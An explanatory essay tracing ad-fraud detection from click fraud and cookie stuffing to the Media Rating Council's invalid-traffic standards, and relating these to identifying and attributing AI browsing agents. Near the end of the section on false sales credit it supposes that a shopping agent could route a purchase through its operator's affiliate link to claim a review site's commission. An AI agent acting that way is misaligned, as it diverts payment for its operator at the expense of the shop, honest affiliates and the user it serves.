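# What Decades of Ad-Fraud Detection Imply for Identifying and Attributing AI Agents

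## How online ads are counted and what identifying an AI agent involves

Online advertising is the sale of space on websites, in apps and in streamed video to companies that want to reach people. Advertisers mostly pay for every thousand times an ad appears or for every click. Software can load and click ads as easily as people can, so for more than twenty years the industry has had to work out which visits come from people, who is responsible for the ones that don't, and whom to trust to check. Shops, payment firms and governments now face much the same problem with AI browsing agents, which are software in which an AI model operates a web browser to carry out a task for someone.

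### From page load to invoice

When a reader opens a news article, code in an empty rectangle on the page calls the website's supply-side platform, or SSP, which the trade publication Digiday defines as the technology websites use to manage and sell their ad space. The SSP sends a bid request to an auction, which it often runs itself. The request contains the page's address, the size of the space and some details of the visitor. Demand-side platforms, or DSPs, bid on behalf of advertisers. Each DSP compares the request with its advertisers' instructions and returns a price. The highest bid wins within a fraction of a second, and the reader's browser fetches and displays the ad.

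Advertisers pay verification companies to check whether their ads reached real people. These companies try to catch invalid traffic, meaning visits, views or clicks that the industry standard excludes from the counts advertisers pay on. They can do this at two points. Pre-bid filtering screens out a suspect visitor before the DSP bids, and post-serve filtration removes the view from the count after the browser has received the ad. The Media Rating Council (MRC), the US body that writes the standard and accredits measurement companies after audits, avoids the word "fraud" because it "implies intent that cannot always be discerned" (*MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid*, 2025).

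Money moves in the opposite direction, from the advertiser to the DSP, then to the SSP, and finally to the website, with the DSP and SSP each keeping a fee. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, tracks these flows every quarter. For the second quarter of 2026, ANA (2026) put transaction costs at 27.2% of spending, and average prices per thousand impressions at $6.55 for its lower-performing advertisers and $7.90 for the higher-performing ones. At roughly $7 per thousand views, about $1.90 goes to the companies in between and $5.10 to the website, or about half a cent a view. This is only a rough guide, since connected television makes up 41.6% of the spending in the benchmark and a news site's own figures will differ.

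Checking is cheap by comparison. DoubleVerify (2026) reports an average fee of $0.07 per thousand measured transactions in 2025, which is 1% of that $7. Across 9.5 trillion transactions, the fee comes to about $665 million, most of the company's $748.3 million revenue.

If nobody removes a bot's view, the website, the SSP and the DSP all earn the same from it as from a person's. DoubleVerify earns by the volume it measures, not by the number of bots it finds. In the last quarter of 2025, a little under a tenth of its revenue came from the platforms and websites that sell ads. DoubleVerify's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also lists as a business risk its reliance on buying platforms, selling platforms and social networks, whose traffic it checks, to accept and integrate its technology. The ANA benchmark puts spending lost to invalid traffic at 0.1%, but that figure can include only the invalid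 traffic that somebody caught.

### Impressions and clicks

An impression is one showing of an ad. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the online ad industry's trade association, has defined it in two rather different ways. The IAB's *The Anatomy of a Video Impression* (2024) defines it as "a person's exposure to the content of an advertisement". The working rule for desktop display ads, in the IAB Tech Lab and Media Rating Council's *Desktop Display Impression Measurement Guidelines* (2017), counts a machine event. The ad carries a tracking asset, often a one-pixel image, and the counter adds one when it answers the browser's request for that asset. The browser must have loaded the ad and at least begun to render (draw) it, but no part of the ad has to be on the screen. PPC Land, a trade news site, dates the first standard for counting impressions to November 2004, and begin-to-render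 counting was still in use in September 2026.

The guidelines place the count as close to the viewer as they can, so sellers may not count an impression when their server picks the ad. But no step between picking an ad and displaying it requires a person, and any software that drives a full browser will trigger the count. Measurers therefore have to filter out automated traffic. The 2017 guidelines require them to remove the invalid traffic that lists and routine checks can catch, but only encourage them to look for bots that pose as people.

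Clicks work similarly. The IAB's *Click Measurement Guidelines* (2009) define a click as the measurement of "a user-initiated action on an ad element" and split it into four stages:

1. The user acts on the ad (an initiated click).
2. The website or its agent logs the action, usually while redirecting the browser (a measured click).
3. The browser's request reaches the advertiser's site (a received click).
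4. The advertiser's page loads (a resolved click).

Sellers charge for the measured click because they cannot know at that point whether the advertiser's page will load. An advertiser's log can therefore show fewer clicks than the seller's without any fraud, because users give up or pages fail. The advertiser cannot easily audit the difference. The IAB does not expect sellers to disclose which individual clicks they discarded, since a fraudster could use that information to reverse-engineer the filter. It also concedes that the parties can rarely know a user's true intent and that some click fraud will probably never be discovered.

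### What a website can see of its visitor

A website's only information about a visitor is what arrives over the connection and what a script on the page can read from the visitor's browser.

| Signal | What it suggests | How a visitor can change it |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The network and rough location; whether a hosting company owns the address | Send the traffic through another machine |
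| User agent string | The browser and operating system, by the visitor's own account | Edit the text |
| Browser characteristics | Screen size, time zone, fonts, number of processor cores | Set the browser to return other values |
| Behaviour | Typing rhythm, scrolling, pointer movement | Generate imitation events |

The IP address is the only one of these that a visitor cannot simply make up, because the server sends the page to that address and a visitor using a false one would receive nothing. Visitors who want to hide their own address usually route traffic through someone else's machine, often on a household connection. The user agent string, which is meant to identify the browser or bot, is easy to fake because the visitor's software writes it.

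Software under the visitor's control supplies every browser characteristic a website reads, so even a large set of them can be falsified. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of seven AI browsing agents on a purpose-built test website, derived 418 features from these characteristics. On a Mac where four of the agents returned a 1440x900 screen and Los Angeles time, a fifth, the open-source agent Skyvern, returned a 1920x1080 screen and New York time. Behaviour also reaches the website as events that the browser reports, so a program could invent those too, but doing so convincingly takes more work. In the study, the agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, while the 56 students who did the same tasks left a continuous trail of movement.

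Detection from these signals thus relies on inference from evidence that the visitor supplies, or at least routes, and it works best on visitors who are careless or not trying to hide. The routine checks in the Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) include matching addresses against data centres known as consistent sources of invalid traffic, and discarding user agent strings that do not belong to a browser. The data-centre rule exempts legitimate browsing through a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software on a remote server. In 2020 that covered, for instance, an office worker on a remote desktop. An AI agent that browses from a data centre at a person's request closely resembles this exempt use, which makes the rule awkward to apply.

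A website can also ask visitors to prove who they are. A login ties a visit to an account, and some agents now send requests with a cryptographic signature that shows which operator's key signed them. Neither method identifies visitors who decline to take part.

### AI browsing agents, remote and local

Most AI software that reads the web fetches pages automatically rather than browsing them as a person would. Crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot collect pages to train models, and others build search indexes or fetch a page to help a chatbot answer a question. A crawler that downloads only a page's text never renders the ads, so it produces no impressions.

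A browsing agent does, because it uses a real browser. The agent software sends the current state of the page to a language model as underlying code, a screenshot or both. The model returns an instruction, such as to click a button or type into a field. Automation software carries it out in the browser, the page changes, and the process repeats. This is enough for ordinary errands. All seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested managed to book a flight, shop and post in a forum on the test site, typically within three minutes per task.

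The information a website receives depends heavily on where the agent's browser runs. Two of the seven agents, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, ran in the cloud on machines their operators control. An agent's operator is the company or person that runs it, as distinct from the user it acts for. Requests from these two agents come from the operator's infrastructure, and the machines can look odd. Manus nearly always presented itself as a Linux computer with six processor cores, and it reported Coordinated Universal Time and no installed fonts.

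The other five, among them Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet browser, ran on the user's own computer. A website they visit sees a home internet address, a common browser's user agent string and, unless the agent overrides them as Skyvern did, the user's screen and time zone. An agent in the user's everyday browser may also have the user's cookies and logins. Wang and colleagues conclude that the IP address and user agent string cannot separate such agents from people. Browser characteristics did little better at separating some of the agents from one another. On the study's Mac, Claude, OpenAI's Atlas and the open-source Browser Use produced identical values because the script had measured properties of the Mac.

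Where an agent runs also affects who holds the records. A cloud agent's requests come from the operator's machine, so the operator can log them. A local agent's requests can be traced over the network only as far as the user's home, although a company that supplies the model may have its own records. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home is both its user and its operator.

### One purchase, four questions

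Say a user tells an agent to buy a pair of running shoes for under $100. The agent reads a review site, follows its link to a shop, and lands on a page that also shows a sock brand's ad. It orders the shoes with the user's saved card.

Identifying an AI agent means establishing that a visitor is automated and which agent or operator is behind it. An online shop may manage only the first. For example, a pointer that jumps from button to button shows that the visitor is automated but provides little evidence of which agent or operator is behind it.

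Attribution of responsibility means linking the agent's action to a person or organisation that answers for it. Suppose the order comes through as ten pairs. The user may have typed the wrong number, the operator's software may have misread the instruction, or someone may have planted text on the review site that misled the model. The agent's name would not show which of these happened, so the shop would need some record of what the user had authorised.

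Accountability means that someone harmed, or an authority, can impose a consequence on the responsible party. It can fail even when attribution succeeds, for example if the operator is known but has no contract with the shop and is outside the jurisdiction of the shop's courts. The consequences can also harm a bystander. Digiday reported that a mid-sized ad buyer stopped all its spending on the online magazine Salon after Integral Ad Science, a verification company, raised an alert about invalid traffic there. A consultant who works for Salon attributed the alert to a spike in visits from AI agents. Salon lost the income, and none of these events affected the agents' operators.

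Sales credit is the decision about which ad or partner the shop pays for the sale. Here the review site probably collects a commission, because its link left a marker in the browser. The ad industry calls this "attribution", a confusing term here because it doesn't determine who is responsible for the order of ten pairs of shoes. The shop can award the credit without noticing that software placed the order. The IAB's 2009 guidelines define a conversion, the industry's word for a sale or similar result, as a change in the status of "a browser, or registered user". That definition also covers an agent's purchase.

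The sock brand owes about 0.7 cents for the impression at the price used above, unless a filter removes the impression. It is unsettled whether a filter should. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) still applies the 2020 invalid-traffic standard and lists exposure through an agent with a human involved among its "grey-areas".

The ad industry is a useful precedent because it has long dealt with automated visitors, payment per event and paid checkers, and has left a record of what went wrong. One difference is that non-human visits were worthless to advertisers by definition, so the task was to find and discard them, whereas the shop in the example has just sold a pair of shoes to a non-human visitor.

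## 2000–2014: click fraud, false sales credit and who loses from them

GoTo.com, a search engine that later became Overture, was the first to sell search ads by the click. Google adopted the model in February 2002 for AdWords, its programme for selling ads beside search results. In March 2003 it added AdSense, which puts the same ads on other people's websites and gives the owners a share of the money. Each programme gave some people a reason to click on ads that did not interest them.

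### Two motives for a fake click

Website owners in AdSense earned more when the ads on their sites got more clicks. Some owners clicked on the ads themselves, some paid other people to do it, and some used software. Wilbur and Zhu call this inflationary click fraud in *Click Fraud*, a 2009 game-theory paper in *Marketing Science*.

Wilbur and Zhu use the term "competitive click fraud" for fake clicks that advertisers make on their rivals' ads. An AdWords advertiser sets a budget, and the ad disappears when the money runs out. Alexander Tuzhilin, in *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* (2006), gives the example of an accounting firm that will pay up to $10 a click to appear beside searches for "tax return", and no more than $100 a day. Ten clicks at $10 use up the budget. A competitor who makes them moves up the list for the rest of the day and may also pay less per click, because there is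 one fewer bidder. Google slowed this down by spreading an ad's appearances over the day. Wilbur and Zhu think competitors mainly want the vacant position, since faking clicks carries some cost and risk, and running up a rival's bill earns nothing by itself.

In a 2006 *Advertising Age* survey of search advertising agencies, cited by Wilbur and Zhu, 42% said they had been victims of click fraud. Asked which kinds they had met, 78% named the inflationary kind and 53% the competitive kind. Tuzhilin also thought that website owners generated a larger percentage of invalid clicks than rival advertisers did, and he attributed most of the problem to small self-service sites such as blogs.

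A burst of fake clicks on a website's ads does not prove that its owner made them, however, even if the owner has an obvious motive. Tuzhilin's list of sources includes competitors and other ill-wishers who click on a site's ads to sabotage it. Google closed the accounts of websites where it had documented abuse, so an owner could lose the account and the income because of someone else's clicks. Even in 2006, recognising a fake click and working out who was responsible for it were separate problems.

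### What an outsider learned about Google's filters

Advertisers brought a class action in Arkansas, Lane's Gifts v. Google, and in 2006 Google agreed to settle it for $90 million. The settlement let an outside expert examine Google's detection methods, according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed 'Reasonable'*. The expert was Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems at New York University's Stern business school, which says he filed his report on 21 July 2006.

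Tuzhilin visited Google three times, interviewed more than a dozen members of its click-quality team and read internal documents. He found that Google ran every click through a series of automatic filters, most of them surprisingly simple. Some applied a fixed rule, such as discarding the second click of a double-click. Others looked for highly unusual behaviour, such as one person clicking 100 times on an ad that usually gets four clicks a week. Software and staff then reviewed the remaining clicks with more time and data. When Google expelled a website, it credited advertisers for all the site's clicks over a certain period, including the valid ones.

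He concluded that Google's efforts were "reasonable", but he could not establish how often the filters were wrong. That would take a sample of clicks already known to be genuine or fake, to count the fakes the filters missed and the genuine clicks they rejected. Google had no such sample, and its engineers told him that an unbiased one was extremely difficult to obtain. He thought it was hard but possible.

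Google offered indirect evidence instead. For example, its existing filters had missed only 2–3% of the invalid clicks that one new filter caught, and later checks found few more. Tuzhilin recognised that the later checks might be poor. The new filter's results are also weak evidence, because filters that one team builds from the same data probably share blind spots. A new filter could therefore catch few additional clicks even if the system was missing a whole class of fakes. Tuzhilin wrote that the evidence was "simply not hard enough for me" and claimed only a moderate degree of certainty for his favourable conclusion. He could say even less about the period from February 2002 to the summer of 2003, when Google relied on three filters and added none, because nobody on the team had been involved at the time.

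He also checked whether Google's business side influenced the filters, and found one serious case. Until March 2005, Google charged for both clicks of a double-click, although it already discarded third and later clicks. Tuzhilin considered the second click invalid because someone who double-clicks out of habit is no more likely to buy than someone who clicks once, and he could not see why Google had taken so long to agree. The change cost the company a "noticeable" amount of revenue, and managers discussed the loss before going ahead. He reasoned that the revenue affected by filtering was small compared with what Google would lose if advertisers stopped trusting it. Google's decision to give up the money fits that reasoning, but it took three years.

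Advertisers were in a poor position to speed it up. Google's reports gave them daily totals and did not show which clicks it had judged valid. Tuzhilin traced this to what he called the "Fundamental Problem" of paying by the click. Because a log does not record why somebody clicked, a search engine can only write working rules, such as the one for double-clicks, and it cannot publish them in full without helping fraudsters. Advertisers therefore have to pay charges they cannot check. Google also sees clicks across its whole network but little of what visitors do after they arrive, while advertisers see only the visits to their own sites.

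Tuzhilin thought the problem could be partly remedied if advertisers came to trust the search engine or if independent auditors checked it. Google now combines the two approaches. According to its *Description of Methodology*, an accounting firm engaged by the Media Rating Council audits Google's click counting, and only the auditors see the details of its filters. Advertisers can look up how many clicks Google removed from a campaign each day. Google does not use filtering from outside companies. The accreditation certifies that Google follows the industry standard and that its processes are accurate, but it does not certify an error rate of the kind Tuzhilin wanted.

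### Who pays for the clicks that nobody catches

In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, suggested that click fraud would correct itself. He reasoned that advertisers would notice that some clicks were bad and bid less, so the "perfect economic solution" was "to let it happen". A colleague at Google soon published a blog post titled "Let Click Fraud Happen? Um, No." Wilbur and Zhu tested the idea in a model in which two advertisers bid for one ad slot and the winner pays the loser's bid for each click.

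Suppose 800 genuine customers click, each of their clicks is worth $1 to either advertiser, and fraudsters add 200 fake clicks. If both advertisers know this, each divides the $800 of value by 1,000 clicks and bids $0.80. The platform collects 1,000 × $0.80, or $800, the same as it would have earned without fraud. The paper's main result for known fraud is that if x% of clicks are fake, bids fall by x%, and neither the advertisers' profits nor the platform's revenue changes.

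Honest websites still lose money. If all the clicks came through partner websites, $160 of the $800 is now paid for fake clicks, and honest websites earn their share of $0.80 per customer instead of $1. The platform also loses if some of the genuine clicks came from its own search page, because it now owes the fraudsters part of the money it would have kept.

The result also depends on advertisers knowing the fraud rate. Wilbur and Zhu do not analyse advertisers who are mistaken about it, but the arithmetic can be extended to them. If both advertisers believe that only 5% of clicks are fake, they bid $0.95, and the platform collects $950 for clicks worth $800. Schmidt's self-correction would bring the $950 back down to $800, but no faster than advertisers discover the true rate.

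Wilbur and Zhu also analyse advertisers who know how likely each level of click fraud is, but not which level will occur. If fake clicks still average 200 a week, but three weeks in four have none and the fourth has 800, the winning advertiser can protect itself with a budget that runs out after 800 clicks. In a week with fraud, the budget runs out halfway through, and the losing advertiser takes over the slot for almost nothing. Because losing the auction now has some value, two equally matched advertisers bid only $0.75 a click, and the platform's revenue falls to $600.

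Now suppose that a genuine click is worth $3 to one of the two advertisers. Dropping out halfway through a week would cost it more than the fake clicks do, so it sets no spending limit. The weaker advertiser still calculates its bid as if it would cap its spending, and can therefore afford $0.875 a click. The stronger one pays that price on every click, including all 1,600 in a bad week, and the platform averages $875 a week.

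| What advertisers know about the fake clicks | Price per click | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both know that 200 in 1,000 are fake | $0.80 | $800 |
| Both wrongly believe that 5% are fake | $0.95 | $950 |
| Number varies; advertisers evenly matched | $0.75 | $600 |
| Number varies; one advertiser values clicks at $3 | $0.875 | $875 on average |

Wilbur and Zhu expect close contests for generic search terms, where click fraud hurts the search engine, and lopsided contests for brand names, where fraud may help it. Uncertainty about the number of fake clicks from websites also makes competitive click fraud worthwhile. When the number is known, the leading advertiser sets a budget too large for a rival to exhaust, so the rival does not try. When it is uncertain, the leader must choose between a small budget, which protects it from dishonest websites, and a large one, which protects it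 from the rival.

Their case for a neutral auditor follows from these results. Advertisers could reasonably suspect a search engine of filtering hard in close auctions and lightly in lopsided ones, and a search engine that filtered hard everywhere could not convincingly show it. An auditor could inspect the filters confidentially, much as Nielsen measures television audiences for both networks and advertisers.

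Mungamuru and Weis (2008), in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, modelled advertisers, websites and ad networks, and concluded that a network does have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. A Stanford report they wrote with Hector Garcia-Molina the same year, *Should ad networks bother fighting click fraud? (yes, they should.)*, reached the same conclusion. In a talk on the model, *Competition & Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, Weis said the incentive is that better filtering gives a network an advantage over its competitors. The example above suggests why. An honest website that earns a share of $0.80 per customer on a network that lets fraud through would earn a share of $1 on one that doesn't, so it has good reason to move. Weis worked at Google, which had an interest in this conclusion, but Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click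 Fraud in Publisher Networks*, also found that a search engine loses by undercounting invalid clicks.

Wilbur and Zhu modelled a single search engine, so the two results do not contradict each other. The disagreement is over whether customers can tell which network filters better. Wilbur and Zhu doubted that competition would solve the problem, because no search engine can reveal enough about its filters to prove they work well, and because advertisers who profit from each click will probably buy from every search engine. Tuzhilin's findings support the first reason, since Google could not measure its own error rate and so had no figure to advertise. Websites can compare what they earn per click, which gives them some basis for choosing a network, but those earnings also depend on bids and on the undisclosed share each network keeps.

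Later work suggests that stricter filtering is not always better. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* (Chen, Kumar and Ray, 2026) models a network that chooses both how strict its detection is and how much it pays websites. Stricter detection also penalises more honest websites, so the network may do best to combine it with higher payments that keep them from leaving. Removing some cheats can backfire if the network then relaxes its detection, because the remaining ones cheat more. In George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026), Chen still advises advertisers to use outside tools and not rely solely on the networks' reports, although the disputes of the 2020s showed that outside checkers paid by fees have incentives of their own.

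### False credit for real sales

In 2006, some analysts hoped that advertisers could escape click fraud by paying only for sales, and Google was reportedly testing the idea. Wilbur and Zhu pointed out that an advertiser who pays per sale has a reason to hide sales. It can also be hard to tell whether the ad seller earned the payment, because a purchase is good evidence that the buyer is real but does not show who persuaded them to buy.

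Shops that pay this way usually run affiliate programmes. An affiliate, such as a blogger or the review site in the running-shoes example, publishes a tagged link to the shop. When a reader clicks the link, their browser stores a cookie, a small file that names the affiliate, and the shop checks for it when the reader buys something. Under the last-click rule, the whole commission goes to the affiliate whose link the reader clicked most recently. The rule is easy to apply, and the shop doesn't have to judge how much each affiliate influenced the sale.

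Cookie stuffing exploits it by planting an affiliate's cookie in the browsers of people who never chose to click on the affiliate's link. Some of them later buy from the shop for reasons of their own, and the shop pays the affiliate a commission on each purchase. Larger shops get more of these purchases, which made eBay an attractive target. In 2008 eBay sued two of its biggest affiliates, Shawn Hogan and Brian Dunning, and their companies. It alleged that their software had planted cookies without any click on an ad and had avoided computers that appeared to be near eBay's offices. Federal prosecutors charged both men in 2010. Both pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in 2014 Hogan was sentenced to five months in prison and Dunning to fifteen.

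The buyers in the eBay cases were real people, so even a perfect bot detector would have missed the fraud. eBay paid for sales it would have made anyway, and when a planted cookie replaced an honest affiliate's, the honest affiliate lost the commission. Ordinary performance figures don't reveal this sort of fraud, because a cheat who claims credit for existing customers appears to bring in excellent ones. *Pitfalls and Fraud in Online Advertising Metrics* (Edelman, 2014) attributes part of the problem to partners who overstate their work and part to advertisers' own mistakes about cause and effect. Advertisers can also defend themselves without detecting fraud at the moment of sale. *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (Edelman, 2009) showed that an advertiser who pays partners later has more time to find improper practices and can punish a cheat by withholding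 the money.

Mobile apps have an equivalent. App makers pay ad networks for each installation that follows a click on an ad, so a network can profit by reporting clicks that never happened and waiting for some of those phones' owners to install the app on their own. In 2017 Uber sued its mobile advertising agency, Fetch Media, alleging that networks the agency had hired did this, which Fetch denied. Long chains of intermediaries make such disputes hard to settle. eWeek's *Ad Networks a Digital Paradise for Cyber-Criminals, Researchers Find* quotes researchers who tried to trace the money behind click fraud and concluded that no single party came close to seeing who gets paid what for a given click.

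*Online Advertising Fraud* (Daswani, Mysen and colleagues, 2008), written with Google's ad traffic quality team, had already observed that page views, form submissions, clicks, downloads and purchases can all cause money to change hands, and that criminals target them for that reason. Fraudsters forge whichever record triggers the payment. For cost-per-click ads that record is the click, which a bot can supply. For affiliate sales it is the cookie, which the fraudster has to plant in real customers' browsers. Proof that a visitor is human therefore protects advertisers only from fraud that relies on fake visitors.

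The dispute over Honey, a browser extension that searches for discount codes at checkout, is about the last-click rule itself. PayPal bought Honey in 2020 for about $4 billion. In December 2024 the YouTube channel MegaLag published an investigation alleging that when a shopper clicked Honey's pop-up, the extension replaced the existing affiliate's cookie with its own, even if it had found no discount. Many of the displaced affiliates were video creators, some of whom had advertised Honey to their audiences. Several creators sued PayPal within weeks. PayPal responded that Honey followed industry practice, including the last-click rule.

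According to PayPal, nobody forged anything, since a real shopper clicked a real button and the rule rewards the most recent click. The creators complained that this click had done nothing to bring about the sale. In March 2025 Google barred Chrome extensions from adding affiliate codes unless the user takes a related action and gets a direct benefit, such as a discount. In November 2025 the federal judge in California hearing the creators' combined case dismissed their complaint but allowed them to amend it. The ruling did not settle who had earned the commissions.

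Like Honey, an AI browsing agent that shops for its user is present at the checkout and controls the last click. The agent that bought the running shoes found them through a review site. If its operator were also an affiliate of the shop, the agent could reach the checkout through the operator's own link, and under the last-click rule the operator would get the review site's commission. The shop could identify the agent's operator from a cryptographic signature on the agent's requests, but could not tell from it whether the operator had done anything to earn the commission.

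## 2014–2020: the industry standard for traffic that does not count

Tuzhilin had suggested independent auditors as one remedy when customers could not check a seller's counts. The United States already had a body, set up because of a dispute about television, that audited audience figures.

### Congress and the broadcast ratings

In 1960 Representative Oren Harris, who chaired the House commerce committee, began to investigate whether radio and television ratings were accurate. The public hearings took place between March 1963 and September 1964, according to PPC Land's *Media Rating Council*. Some ratings firms did badly. Conlan, for example, could not show that it had done its field work, according to the trade paper Weekly Television Digest (1963). The committee still preferred independent audits run by the industry to regulation, according to the Media Rating Council's *History of MRC*.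 The industry paid for a new organisation to run the audits, the Broadcast Rating Council, which is now the Media Rating Council (MRC).

The threat of a law produced audits quickly. By the end of 1963, Nielsen had applied for accreditation and all the other major ratings firms had agreed to it, while the committee's lawyers kept checking on progress. The threat had less effect on what buyers got to see. The committee's staff wanted ratings firms to publish each rating as a range, to show how uncertain a figure from a small sample is, but Weekly Television Digest reported that the new council opposed the idea. Congress got auditors into the ratings firms, but companies that bought and sold on the numbers kept a large say in how the ratings were presented. Television networks, agencies and advertisers still help fund the MRC, according to MediaPost's *The MRC Vs. The JIC*.

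### The Bot Baseline

In 2014 the ANA, the US advertisers' trade body, worked with White Ops, a bot-detection company later renamed HUMAN, to find out how many of its members' ads went to bots. In August and September, 36 companies put White Ops's detection code into ads from 181 campaigns, and the code examined 5.5 billion impressions. Their report, *The Bot Baseline* (2014), attributed 11% of display impressions and 23% of video impressions to bots.

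The headline projection of $6.3 billion in losses for 2015 came from multiplying those rates by estimates of worldwide spending. Eleven per cent of $40 billion in display ads is $4.4 billion, and 23% of $8.3 billion in video ads is $1.9 billion. The projection assumes that 36 volunteers from a US trade body were typical of advertisers everywhere, and that advertisers paid the average price for every view by a bot.

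Some of the resulting errors would make the figure too low. White Ops found a year later that display ads priced above $10 per thousand had 39% more bots than cheaper ones, so bots probably took a larger share of the money than of the impressions. Bot sellers also seem to have known about the study, which the ANA had announced publicly. One participant's bot rate fell from 41% on 2 August to 4% two days later and stayed low until the end of August, when the study was supposed to finish. White Ops kept measuring in secret, and by 9 September the rate was back to 38%.

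Other errors could have raised or lowered the estimate. Each company chose which ads to measure, and some agencies and websites refused to allow the code. White Ops published no error rate for its detector, and because it sells bot detection, it stood to benefit from a high estimate.

| Published | Advertisers | Projected worldwide loss | Where the projection came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | 36 | $6.3 billion for 2015 | Measured bot rates times worldwide spending |
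| January 2016 | 49 | $7.2 billion for 2016 | An unchanged bot rate plus 15% growth in spending |
| 2017 | 49 | $6.5 billion for 2017 | A projection for the general market; participants' own rates would have given $3.3 billion |
| May 2019 | 50 | $5.8 billion for 2019 | Only bots that advertisers paid for; search and social media left out |

The rise from $6.3 billion to $7.2 billion was no evidence that fraud had got worse. In White Ops and the ANA's *2015 Bot Baseline* (2016), the average advertiser's bot rate had moved by 0.2 percentage points, and $7.2 billion is the earlier figure plus 15%. Of the 28 companies that took part in both years, every one with a bot rate above 10% in the first year improved, and all 11 with a rate below 5% got worse. White Ops concluded that advertisers needed constant vigilance, but the same pattern would appear if rates varied partly by chance, because an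 unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

By 2017 the participants no longer represented the market. ANA (2017) said that they had broken free of general market trends, and MediaPost's *Bot Fraud Estimated At $6.5B Globally In 2017, ANA Says* (2017) noted that extrapolating from their results would have halved the $6.5 billion estimate. The participants may have become better at avoiding bots, but then the $6.5 billion must be based on something other than their measured rates. Other researchers estimated exposure to ad fraud at anywhere from 2% to 90%, and the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) concluded that no widely available method could establish the absolute rate.

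Comparisons within each study are more trustworthy than the totals because they apply the same detector to different kinds of traffic. In 2014, bots accounted for 52% of impressions from visitors that websites acquired through third parties. Most bots visited real websites with real readers, and 67% of bot traffic came from household internet addresses because criminals ran the bots on hacked home computers. Only 18% came from hosting companies.

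### What the standard excludes

The Media Rating Council (MRC) published the first version of its invalid-traffic standard in October 2015 and a much-expanded revision in June 2020. It defines invalid traffic as activity that falls short on quality or completeness, or that for some other reason is not "legitimate traffic that should be included" in the figures. The second half of this definition is nearly circular, and the lists of examples that follow it show more clearly what counts as invalid. Automation is one reason for excluding a view, but views by people can also be invalid, as in click farms, where workers click on ads for pay.

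Because the definition does not depend on intent, a measurement company can discard a view without working out who caused it or why. This makes the definition workable for billions of impressions, but the resulting count of invalid traffic does not show who was responsible for it.

The MRC splits invalid traffic into two categories according to how hard it is to detect.

| | General invalid traffic (GIVT) | Sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) |
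|---|---|---|
| How measurers find it | Lists and routine checks | Analysis that combines several sources of data, often with human investigators |
| Examples | Crawlers that declare themselves; data centres known for invalid traffic; pages a browser loads in advance and nobody opens; ads delivered at a size of one pixel | Bots posing as people; hijacked home computers; click farms; ads hidden behind other ads; websites under false names; cookie stuffing |
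| Duty to filter | Every accredited measurer | Encouraged, and compulsory for some products |
| What customers see | The counts removed | A total for the whole campaign |

The same software can fall into either category. A crawler with its own name in the user agent string is GIVT, while one with Chrome's user agent string is SIVT if detecting it takes advanced analysis. The MRC expects some kinds of SIVT to become GIVT over time, as the industry learns to detect them with lists.

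One SIVT category covers machines that produce both valid and invalid traffic. If malware loads ads on a home computer while its owner reads the news, the measurer has to remove the malware's impressions and try to keep the owner's. An AI agent working in its user's browser similarly mixes its traffic with the user's, though no malware is involved.

The MRC also forbids measurers from labeling the traffic that remains after filtering as "human". Even the full set of SIVT techniques does not verify that a person is present, and some human activity is invalid. Platforms may use logged-in accounts as evidence that traffic is valid, but they must support that evidence with continuing analysis of what the accounts do.

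### Shared lists

GIVT filtering is supposed to give the same result whoever does it, so that a website and an advertiser using different measurers do not dispute the bill. Most of it therefore relies on shared lists. The main list of bots is the IAB/ABC International Spiders and Bots List, which the Alliance for Audited Media, an industry auditor, maintains for the IAB Tech Lab. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an anti-fraud body that the ANA and two other trade associations announced in November 2014, runs a list of data-centre IP addresses.

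TAG lists only addresses where it does not expect people to be browsing, which leaves out data centres that carry traffic from both people and machines. The MRC goes further and requires measurers, as a starting point, to filter invalid traffic from the three largest hosting companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with exceptions for legitimate users whose connections pass through them. Measurers may use their own lists instead if they can show an auditor that these work at least as well. They must also report new sources of GIVT so that the lists improve for everyone.

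Lists work well for crawlers whose operators want websites to recognise them. A website may have invited some of these crawlers, for instance to check whether its pages suit a brand's ads, and the MRC encourages measurers to report them separately so that their visits do not count against the website. But a list of data centres would have missed the two-thirds of bot traffic that White Ops traced to household addresses. White Ops also pointed out that the IAB's list was not designed to track criminal botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The compulsory part of the standard thus mostly catches bots whose operators identify them openly or disguise them carelessly.

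The MRC required SIVT filtering only for certain products, including those that report what kinds of people saw an ad. A company seeking accreditation for SIVT detection must cover every category that applies to what it measures.

### Traffic that nobody can judge

Both kinds of filter need information from the visitor's device, but they do not always receive it. A browser may restrict this information for privacy, the website may accept only a one-pixel tracking image, or a bot may block the measurer's script. Before 2020, a company could report a low rate of invalid traffic without saying how many impressions it had been unable to examine. The 2020 revision requires companies to publish a decision rate, the number of impressions they had enough information to judge divided by the number they set out to measure.

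In the MRC's example, a measurer has full information on 80 of a campaign's 100 impressions, partial but sufficient information on 5, insufficient information on 5, and none on 10. Its decision rate is 85%, and it reports the other 15 impressions as unknown. It must not assume they are valid or invalid, and must exclude them from its rate of invalid traffic.

Suppose the measurer then finds 5 bots among the 85 and reports a rate of 5 in 85, or 5.9%. Even if all 85 verdicts are right, the campaign contained anywhere from 5 to 20 invalid impressions. A buyer who sees only the 5.9% would have to assume that the unknown impressions resemble the rest, which is doubtful when bots have a reason to be among the unknowns. White Ops and the ANA's *2018-2019 Bot Baseline* (2019) described large botnets that blocked whichever detection tools they could not fool.

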